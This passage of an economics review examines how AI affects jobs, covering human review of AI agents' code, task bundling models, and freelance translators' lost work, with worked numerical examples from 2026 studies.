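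The cases also suggest watching how much people invest in new workers. American horse breeders, who had to judge what a colt would be worth several years later, cut back while farms were still working the horses they had. In the 1930s, the number of young telephone operators fell almost four times as fast as the total number of operators. Hospitals and trainee doctors face a decision similar to the breeders', since a radiologist's specialist training takes five or six years.

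Fewer people may enter an occupation for other reasons, though. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, worries that talk of replacement will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage of radiologists. Jones argues that AI may remove the routine work on which beginners learn while the occupation survives. A fall in new entrants is therefore stronger evidence of replacement if experienced workers' pay is also falling, since a shortage of recruits would normally raise their pay.

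By these measures, American radiologists show some of the signs that replacement is possible, including successful trials in breast screening. The signs that would indicate when replacement will happen have not appeared so far, because pay and the number of training positions have both risen.

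## Human review and integration of AI agents' work

AI agents can now write a program, a report or a contract with little help, but people still do much of the work before and after. This last-mile work has six parts, shown here for a software change and a supplier contract.

| Edge task | Software change | Supplier contract |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what is wanted | Describe a fault and how the program should behave | Say what the company is buying and on what terms |
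| Supplying context | Explain the project's rules on tests and style | Explain past disputes with the supplier |
| Checking the output | Read the code and try it out | Compare the draft with the agreed terms |
| Fitting it into existing systems | Combine it with other people's changes | Reconcile it with contracts already in force |
| Handling exceptions | Step in when the agent gets stuck or the change fails in use | Renegotiate a clause that the supplier rejects |
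| Taking responsibility | Approve the release and answer for faults | Sign it |

The best evidence on these tasks comes from software, because programmers' tools record who wrote, reviewed and released each change.

### One software change from request to release

On GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, a change often starts as an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) describe the next steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. A developer edits a separate copy of the code, saves the edits in bundles called commits, and submits a pull request, asking colleagues to inspect the change. If they approve, someone merges it into the project's main code. The people who run the project, called maintainers, periodically package the merged changes into a numbered release for users.

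Since May 2025, developers have been able to assign an issue to GitHub's own agent as they would to a colleague. The agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and submits a draft pull request. Then it notifies the developer, who can ask for revisions or merge the change.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example of an error that a person may still catch. Claude Opus 4.8, then the best model on their test, was asked to make a program send all its warnings through one new function. Each warning had to begin with the word "warning" and appear on the error channel whatever the user's settings. The model was also given the project's rules on testing and formatting. It used the new function for the first line of each long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error channel. Users would have noticed no difference, but if a maintainer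 later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would reach it. The project's maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the change.

In this example, people wrote the request and the rules and decided what was acceptable, and the agent did everything in between. The agents that Demirer and colleagues studied also stop at the pull request. People still decide how to combine the changes into a project and when to release it.

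### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and accounts for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

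The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He et al. estimate that AI accounts for a factor of between 1.5 and the full 2.09, because part of the increase reached all developers at once and could have had other causes. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

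The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the company changed how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote comments on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | 50% | 50% |
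| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number of them. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. If the "before" shares apply to early 2025, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. Measured by number of reviews, AI therefore still complemented human reviewers in April 2026. The hours spent on review may have grown much less, because an approval without comment can take seconds.

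He and colleagues describe human attention as the new bottleneck. They find that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably wasn't due to worse code. The company still reached its target by letting AI review changes that no human read, so human review limited output only as long as the company insisted on it.

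Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to modify. The researchers also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

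Human review has also declined in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among contributors the analysis calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent.

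### Why far more code has meant few more releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive AI tools. The earliest tools suggested code as the developer typed, later ones worked under the developer's supervision, and the latest worked alone. Because so many developers now use AI privately, the researchers compared each one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of all three kinds of tool:

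| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. If it is zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, and if it is above 1, enough code can make up for any shortage of effort. They estimate it at 0.25.

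Suppose code and human effort initially matter equally at some stage, and human effort is fixed. With an elasticity of 0.25, twice as much code raises that stage's output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. Further code adds almost nothing. Output can then grow only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work at that stage.

Slow human review is a plausible cause of the gap, but the figures do not separate its effect from other causes. Colleagues usually review a change only after the author submits a pull request, so their reviews cannot explain why 17 times as many lines of code became only 2.5 times as many pull requests. Some of that difference may come from wordier code. The number of releases may also understate progress, because each release now contains almost twice as many changes as before if developers merge most of their pull requests.

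Users may also limit the value of new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people take time to find them. Either way, hiring more reviewers would lead to more apps but not necessarily more use.

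Results inside AI companies may be better. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that code is as good and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

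### How often maintainers would merge an agent's work

Programmers usually test an agent's code automatically, but code can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. The adjustment mattered because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the same projects had already merged.

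METR does not treat the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on AI. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after feedback. The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so they are well behind current models.

FrontierCode is a more recent test from the coding company Cognition. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed the faults that would make them reject a change, along with lesser criteria such as readability. A solution with any of the serious faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for the criteria they meet. In October, the best model in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) was Claude Opus 5.5, with 45.5 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 per cent for Claude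 Fable 5.2.

These scores give a lower bound on the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. A solution with a serious fault scores zero and any other scores at most 100 per cent, so an average of 49.1 per cent means that at least 49.1 per cent of solutions had no serious fault. If the acceptable solutions scored 80 per cent on average, about 61 per cent of all solutions would have been acceptable.

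The tasks are also harder than typical programming work. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 per cent on the previous version, before Cognition added tasks requiring larger changes and set stricter criteria. At He and colleagues' company, where AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end, developers merged about 85 per cent of them. Those developers could direct the agents and send work back, so the merge rate reflects the work of both people and AI.

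The failures that Cognition describes mostly concern requirements that nobody wrote down. An agent might fix a bug where the request mentions it but leave the same bug in similar code nearby. It might also write a new function when the project already has one that would work. Agents do well when the instructions are detailed, so people can either write longer instructions or spend more time checking the results.

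### Employment and pay

More review work does not necessarily create more reviewing jobs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers rose by about half, but so did the number of developers, judging by the growth in total output and output per developer. The company therefore seems to have given its developers more to review instead of moving people into reviewing. The number of reviewers per pull request fell by half, but a similar fall among telephone operators was a poor warning sign that automation would replace them.

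Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues measure what reviewers earn. Their findings support the view that human checking in software grew up to early 2026, but they do not establish that jobs or pay have grown in checking, integration or data work for AI. Rising pay for experienced reviewers relative to other developers would be a sign that human review was scarce. It would also make automating review more worthwhile, just as hand weavers' high pay made the power loom more worthwhile.

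### Why a changing world could keep people in work

AI systems need people to approve their output and also to do *human data work*, which means scoring AI answers, writing the scoring rules, auditing results and dealing with unusual cases. AI developers use this work to improve the systems. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Last Mile* that it will continue for as long as the world keeps changing, though many people expect it to disappear once AI is good enough.

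They treat the results of this work as a stock that wears out, like a road that needs repair. A new model or software tool can make old scoring rules useless, users start asking for different things, and organisations change their standards or face new laws. In the model's long-run balance, the share of all workers who do human data work is

*s* = *γδ* / (*γδ* + (1 − *α*)(*r* + *δ*)).

Here *δ* is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year, *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1 per cent, *α* is capital's weight in production, and *r* is the interest rate. If *γ* is 0.05, *δ* is 0.2, *α* is one third and *r* is 0.05, the share is about 5.7 per cent. It falls to 3.6 per cent if *δ* is 0.05, and to zero if nothing wears out. Ansari and colleagues estimate a long-run share of 5 to 7 per cent of workers.

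The formula does not include how much work a data worker does in an hour. If better tools doubled that amount, demand for the work would also double in the model, and the share would stay the same. This is like assuming that the price elasticity of demand is 1. If organisations wanted only slightly more scoring and auditing when it became cheaper, better tools would reduce the number of people doing it.

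The model also assumes that only people can do the work. In the example above, if AI did the work of 3 per cent of the workforce at no cost, the human share would fall by half, to about 2.8 per cent. If it did the work of 6 per cent, the human share would be zero, even though the stock would wear out as fast as before. Changing conditions therefore mean that AI systems will have to be kept up to date, but not necessarily by people.

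In a fuller version of Ansari and colleagues' model, new kinds of task keep appearing, and people move to those for which nobody has written scoring rules yet. People would keep this work as long as new kinds of task appeared faster than AI learned to write the rules for them. The model also predicts a premium for work that needs rare judgement and little more than the going global rate for simple labelling.

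### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, but the cost of checking the result is not, because checking depends on human time and experience. The need for human checking therefore limits how much AI output people can safely use. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because users can judge the results in seconds.

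If an agent can write a safety analysis for $1 but an expert needs a day to check it, a company may be tempted to use it unchecked. Competitors may do the same, and some of the harm from mistakes would fall on other people. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to use more and more unverified output. The company in He and colleagues' study fits part of this prediction, because it let a growing share of its code through without human review. But AI checked most of that code, and reversals did not rise suddenly.

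Catalini and colleagues also expect human checkers to become scarcer. Beginners learn by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts. Meanwhile, experts write down what they know in a form that can train AI systems to replace them, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". FrontierCode shows how this could happen. Its maintainers spent weeks turning their judgement into explicit criteria, and AI models now apply some of those criteria, such as whether code is readable. Cognition built the test to measure AI models, but companies could use similar criteria to train them.

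If the supply of experts falls while demand for checking grows, their pay should rise, which would also increase the reward for building a reliable AI checker. Scarcity is therefore a stronger reason to expect good pay for human reviewers in the near future than to expect their work to last.

### When AI checks the work of AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose agents submit 100 faulty changes and an AI reviewer catches 90 per cent of ordinary faults. A company that had tested the reviewer only on ordinary faults would expect it to miss 10. But if 40 of the faults came from a misunderstanding of the request that the reviewer shared, it would miss those 40 and 6 of the other 60, for a total of 46.

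Human reviewers miss problems too. An agent that helped Cognition audit its tasks found a security hole in code that a project's maintainers had accepted. In 80 per cent of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because auditing revealed cases that the original had overlooked. An AI reviewer might be worse than an expert with an hour to spare but better than a busy colleague who approves a change without comment. At He and colleagues' company, reviews without comments had become more than twice as common as reviews with them.

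Even if AI became better than people at checking code, someone would still have to decide what the software should do and answer for its failures. These tasks need not employ many people, because the work does not grow in proportion to the number of changes. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A manager can make that decision once for a whole class of changes, however many the agents submit.

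## When a job survives the automation of most of its tasks

At a financial services event in New York in May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a hopeful account of what AI will do to jobs. He said that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth expands to fill the working day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei was recalling arguments by the economist Alex Imas and by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. But Amodei also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

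### The last ten per cent

Workers who do only the last tenth of a job can each handle ten times as many cases. Employment therefore falls unless customers want many more cases or each case takes up more of a worker's time. Gans uses the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. Suppose a case used to take ten hours at $100 an hour, nine of them spent on documents, and clients bought 100 cases a month. Software now does the document work for $100 a case. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the effect on lawyers' hours depends on what they do with the time they save:

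| | Lawyer's hours per case | Price per case | Cases | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | $1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lawyer does only the last hour | 1 | $200 | 500 | 500 |
| Lawyer spends two more hours on strategy | 3 | $400 | 250 | 750 |
| Better advice also raises demand by a third | 3 | $400 | 333 | 1,000 |

Lawyers who do only the last hour of each case lose half their work, even though they sell five times as many cases. They would need a demand elasticity of about 1.43 to keep all of it. Spending extra time on strategy recovers some of the lost hours, but the rest return only if clients value the better advice enough to buy more. Amodei's hopeful scenario therefore needs either very responsive demand or, as in the O-ring model, a remaining task that workers do better when they give it more attention.

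Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans draws on research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether a machine takes over the more expert or the less expert part of a job. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes their comparison of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both spent much of their time on arithmetic, tables and hunting for discrepancies, which computers took over. Accounting clerks' wages rose, while inventory clerks' wages fell.

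The same task can be an easier part of one job and a harder part of another. If a machine takes over the easier part of a job, fewer people qualify for what remains, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the harder part, more people can do the job, so wages can fall while employment rises. The evidence on employment is mixed. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that only automation of the harder part predicted stagnant wages and job losses. The wage result fits the theory, but easier entry should have increased employment, not reduced it. With only 39 countries, the study also had limited statistical power.

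Researchers often rate an occupation with a task-exposure score, the share of its work that AI could do or speed up. Measured by hours, the lawyers' score would be 90 per cent in every row of the table, whether they lost half their work or none. The score also doesn't reflect how many tasks a job has. Imas argues that because adopting AI is costly, firms are more likely to pay for it when it can do the whole job, which is easier when the job has few tasks.

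A job may also shrink long before AI can do all of it. In *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Peter McCrory's observation that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any single occupation in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics. This gap protects workers only if the tasks in their jobs cannot be separated.

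### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If firms can separate the tasks cheaply, the job is a *weak bundle*, and AI does that task alone while the job narrows to the other. If separating them is expensive, the job is a *strong bundle*. AI then improves the worker's performance, but the worker still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

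In a hypothetical call centre, a worker spends 8 minutes of a 10-minute call looking up the account and 2 calming an angry customer. With AI's help, the look-up takes 4 minutes, so the whole call takes 6. If AI does the look-up alone, the worker needs only the 2 minutes with the customer, plus some time to find out what has already happened. Splitting the call this way is cheaper if catching up takes less than 4 minutes. If it takes 1 minute, the worker spends only 3 minutes on the call. If it takes 5, the worker would spend 7, so the firm leaves the job whole.

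To keep everyone busy, the number of calls has to rise by two-thirds if the job stays whole and more than triple if it splits. Garicano and colleagues find that even a weakly bundled job can keep its workers while demand for the product responds strongly to lower prices, but that AI reduces demand for their labour once product demand becomes inelastic enough. The Noahpinion post *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* interprets the model as predicting that strongly bundled jobs will last until AI becomes extremely good.

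Pay can fall in a narrowed job even if the number of workers does not. Garicano told Markus' Academy that the real threat to workers is unbundling, because it may leave a shell of a job that many more people can do. In the call centre, somebody who can calm customers but knows nothing about accounts could now apply.

### What holds a bundle together

Garicano, writing on his blog Silicon Continent, gives three reasons why some bundles are strong, one of which is unpredictable demand. A call about a simple fault may turn out to involve a serious problem with the customer's account, so the company cannot send each call to the right worker in advance. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time with a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed people to recognise what customers left unsaid and to prevent the sort of exchange that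 ends up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from routine calls would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". This is one manager's judgement, and a better model would need fewer switches.

A job can also survive because doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient, for example, reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. *Workflows and Automation* models a similar effect. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones barely raises output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output much more, since firms can then use the machines fully. A company could therefore gain little from years of partial automation and then have a strong reason to automate the rest.

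The remaining reason is joint responsibility for the result. When AI drafts a contract and a person signs it, nobody can easily tell whose contribution caused a mistake, and banks, regulators and clients want someone to hold responsible. Garicano extends the argument to managers, who decide matters that contracts don't cover, such as whether the electrician or the plumber works on a wall first. People accept such decisions partly because they can sue, dismiss or publicly blame the person who made them. Courts, professional licences and company registers, which took centuries to develop, have no equivalent for AI.

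Like approving software changes, taking responsibility for the result does not necessarily need many people unless the law requires a person to examine each case. A client who cannot sue an AI agent can still sue the company that used it, and the company can insure itself.

### Chains of AI steps

Jobs can also change suddenly because of the order in which people do their tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or prompt AI to do it and check the result. If each attempt at prompting and checking takes *t* minutes and succeeds with probability *q*, the person needs 1/*q* attempts and *t*/*q* minutes on average.

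AI can also do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last one, an arrangement called an AI chain. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the expected time is *t* for the last step divided by the product of all the success probabilities. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, whose times are in minutes here:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
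|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 are faster by hand and step 3 is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only about 26 per cent of the time, but each attempt needs only one 4-minute check, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. Step 2 then goes to AI, even though AI fails at it 70 per cent of the time and a person would do it in half the time. People can therefore lose a last-mile task before AI is good at it.

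Automating one more step can remove several pieces of human work. Suppose a job has five steps, each check takes 4 minutes, and AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time at every step except the third. A person checks the AI's work after step 2, does step 3 by hand in 6 minutes, and checks again after step 5. Including repeat attempts, this takes 14.9 minutes on average. Once AI succeeds at step 3 more than about 33 per cent of the time, it takes less time to have AI do all five steps with one check at the end, which removes both the manual step and one of the two checks.

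In this example, checking takes about 9 minutes before the switch and 15 just after it, because the chain often fails and the person has to check it again. Checking time falls to about 8 minutes when step 3 succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and to about 5 minutes at 95 per cent. If one person did all the human work, their hours would hardly change on the day of the switch. If three people had shared it, two would lose this work at once and the third would temporarily have more to do than before.

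This depends on a long chain taking no longer to check than a short one. If checking all five steps took 8 minutes instead of 4, the chain would save time only if AI succeeded at step 3 at least about two-thirds of the time. The model also assumes that the checker always notices a failure from the final output, which is doubtful for a long report or a large software change.

The order of the steps can determine whether a firm uses AI. In another example by Demirer and colleagues, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two easier steps are next to each other, a chain covers both and cuts the total time from 28 to about 24. If they alternate with the harder ones, doing everything by hand is fastest.

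An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does research, drafts slides and writes examples in one block of preparation, which AI can do as a chain. A tutor does similar tasks in between diagnosing a student's difficulties and responding to them. Tutors are therefore safer at first, but Demirer and colleagues expect complete AI tutors to affect tutoring once they are good enough. Similarly, scattered tasks kept horses on farms until tractors could do nearly all of them.

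To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with data on what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, for O*NET occupations, from a language model. In both datasets, AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it did. Where the steps AI could do were more scattered, people used it for a smaller share of the work. The results fit the theory, though neighbouring steps may also be alike in ways the ratings miss.

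### Standard interfaces

Hand-offs keep tasks together because whoever takes over the work has to find out what has already happened. The earlier version of *Chaining Tasks* illustrates the trade-off with three tasks. A worker who can do more tasks costs more per hour, but giving each task to a specialist adds hand-offs. The work costs 18.5 with three specialists and 18 with one worker doing the first two tasks, so the firm combines those two. The first specialist needs 3 hours to hand over the work. If this fell to 2.8 hours, the three specialists would cost 17.9 and the firm would split the combined job. A small improvement in hand-offs can therefore split a job even if AI gets no better at the tasks.

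Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches a related result, that whether automating a task splits a job depends on whether using the AI requires knowledge from the job's other tasks. Suppose an insurance adjuster interviews the claimant, estimates the damage and negotiates a settlement. If AI can produce the estimate from a standard form and return it as a standard report, a junior worker can fill in the form and a specialist can negotiate from the report. The job splits because neither worker needs to know everything the other knows. If the AI needs instructions from somebody who has seen the house and heard the claimant's story, the adjuster stays responsible for the estimate and may take on neighbouring tasks as well.

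Gans finds that standard interfaces can cause abrupt reorganisation, whereas smooth improvements in technology usually move job boundaries gradually. The shipping container caused a similar reorganisation, because workers at any warehouse could pack it. AI could also make hand-offs easier, for instance by summarising a case for the next person, which could change job boundaries without automating any tasks. Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. AI can remove the need for some skills, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make hand-offs easier, which favours narrow ones.

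A strong bundle may not protect everyone who depends on it. In Gans' model, the most expert job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. For example, a senior lawyer who reviews AI drafts may keep their job while the firm stops hiring the juniors who used to write them.

### Why strong bundles may not last

Most of Garicano's reasons for keeping tasks together are reasons for one worker to do them all, and that worker could be an AI. In the call centre, splitting a call takes extra time because a person has to catch up on what the AI has done. If AI could also calm the customer, nobody would need to catch up. The unpredictability that protects the human agent would then favour giving the whole call to AI. Spillovers could also favour AI if one system had both the patient's record and the scan. Legal responsibility is different because it does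 not depend on how well AI performs.

Responsibility depends on institutions, though, and legislatures and insurers can change them. Garicano agrees that AI could in principle acquire the legal standing it lacks. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, expects such changes to be slow. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity before it raised productivity. Firms employ people because no contract can cover every situation and because employers cannot fully observe workers' effort or intentions. But hidden effort is a better explanation of why firms hire employees instead of buying work piece by piece than of why they use people at all, since a firm worried about its workers' effort might prefer AI.

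New firms may automate work without waiting for old ones to reorganise. Tawil, in a Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate about AI and labour, lists competition from AI-first businesses among the concerns of those most alarmed about jobs. An insurer that starts with AI has no existing adjuster jobs to reorganise, and it can design the claim form, the estimate and the settlement offer so that few claims need a person.

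Amodei has not consistently held the hopeful view. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January 2026, and that in June, a month after his remark about the last 10 per cent, he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

### Signs that a bundle is weakening

Job advertisements give some evidence of which tasks employers want one person to do. If 10 per cent of a profession's advertisements ask for drafting and 20 per cent ask for negotiation, about 2 per cent would ask for both by chance. If 6 per cent ask for both, the pair appears three times as often as expected. A steady fall in that ratio towards one would suggest that employers were separating the tasks.

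*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) finds new pairs of tasks in 750 million Chinese job advertisements, using a measure of this kind and growth in the number of advertisements and occupations that contain each pair. Technical tasks increasingly appeared together with coordination, documentation and compliance. But advertisements contain a lot of standard wording, so the pattern may reflect changes in how employers write them rather than in what workers do.

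In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) sorted the work in job postings on the freelance platform Upwork into more than 400 standard tasks. Postings that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others and more often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. This looks more like jobs broadening than narrowing. However, freelance clients already buy work in separate pieces, so their postings are weak evidence of whether permanent jobs are about to split.

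Advertisements for only the leftover task would be a stronger sign, especially if they no longer required knowledge of the automated part and offered lower pay. Inside a company, the time a person needs to take over a case from AI would probably change before the advertisements did. In the hypothetical call centre, a fall in that time from 5 minutes to 3 would be enough to split the job, even if AI had not improved at looking up accounts.

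## Where AI has already reduced demand for knowledge workers

Freelance translators are the knowledge workers most likely to have passed the point where automation replaces workers. They lost work as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and lost more as it improved. American employers also have fewer young software developers and customer service representatives than before, but more older ones. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

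### Translators and web developers on a freelance platform

To test their idea of an inflection point, Qiao and colleagues collected work records from a large, unnamed freelance platform. The platform has clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries and publishes each freelancer's full work history. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022 because ChatGPT came out on 30 November and the holidays affect demand.

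Qiao and colleagues used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same months. Suppose translators go from 100 jobs to 85 while the unaffected group goes from 100 to 95. The estimate is that ChatGPT caused 10 of the 15 lost jobs. The researchers chose construction designers as the unaffected group because ChatGPT could do little of their work. They matched each translator or web developer with a designer who had similar experience, prices and client ratings.

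| Change relative to construction designers | Translators | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs accepted | −9.0% | +6.4% |
| Earnings | −29.7% | +66.5% |
| Jobs: effect of the first ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 | −7.1% | +6.3% |
| Jobs: further effect of GPT-4, from March 2023 | −2.5% | +0.1% |

The drop in translators' jobs grew from about 7 per cent in January 2023 to about 12 per cent in October. Experienced translators lost about 14 per cent of their jobs and less experienced ones about 4 per cent. Qiao and colleagues suggest that experience may have mattered less once ChatGPT translated well, or that experienced translators may have expected trouble and started to leave.

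The earnings figures are less precise than they look. Freelancers took no job in their own field in about four months out of five, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers presumably added 1 to each month's earnings before taking logarithms, as is usual. A freelancer who goes from earning nothing to earning $500 then counts as a 501-fold increase. At about $280 a job, a fall of 5.7 percentage points in translators' chance of having work would by itself produce a fall of about 27 per cent in measured earnings. Most of the 29.7 per cent fall therefore probably reflects translators who found no work at all in some months, rather than lower earnings among those who did.

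Construction designers may also be a poor comparison group. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and construction is especially sensitive to them. If demand for construction design fell for that reason, every other field would look better by comparison. Ten of the thirteen fields that Qiao and colleagues examined appeared to gain. Photographers gained the most, at 24 per cent, though ChatGPT could hardly have helped them that much. The web developers' gain is therefore doubtful. The translators' loss is more convincing, because a fall in demand for construction design would have made it look smaller than it was.

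The arrival of GPT-4 allowed a more direct test of the theory. If each occupation has a single inflection point, better AI can turn a gain into a loss but not the reverse. None of the thirteen fields went from loss to gain. Four went from gain to loss: information security, financial planning, contract law, and community management, which is a kind of customer service. But the losses in law and community management could not be statistically distinguished from zero, and the other two were only weakly significant. The results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it.

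GPT-3.5 appeared to increase web developers' work by 6 per cent, but GPT-4 then added almost nothing. The theory predicts this kind of shrinking benefit shortly before the inflection point, though the doubts about the comparison group apply here too.

Qiao and colleagues also counted the jobs that clients filled each week, which measures demand more directly than freelancers' own records do. The number of filled writing jobs fell by about 24 per cent after ChatGPT's release. They could not do the same count for translation and web development because the platform limits data collection.

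### Freelance work since 2023

The data on both occupations end in October 2023, when AI could do far less of a web developer's job than it can now. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises a study of Upwork by Xiang Hui and two colleagues, which covers roughly the same period and possibly the same platform. Freelancers in copy-editing, proofreading and similar work won about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less, which are smaller losses than Qiao and colleagues found. The losses were still growing six to eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and the freelancers with the best records lost the most.

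More recent data suggest that experience has continued to lose value. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to use each freelancer's profile, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would win, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the work most exposed to AI, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent relative to work with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1 per cent, and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers.

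These changes were largest at the end of the period. They are what one would expect if AI makes freelancers' work more alike, giving clients less reason to pay extra for an expert. Siddiq and Zhang could not include people who had closed their accounts before March 2026, and those people may have lost the most work. Their main results also group job categories by exposure to AI, so they do not show whether translators have continued to lose work.

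### Young software developers and customer service staff

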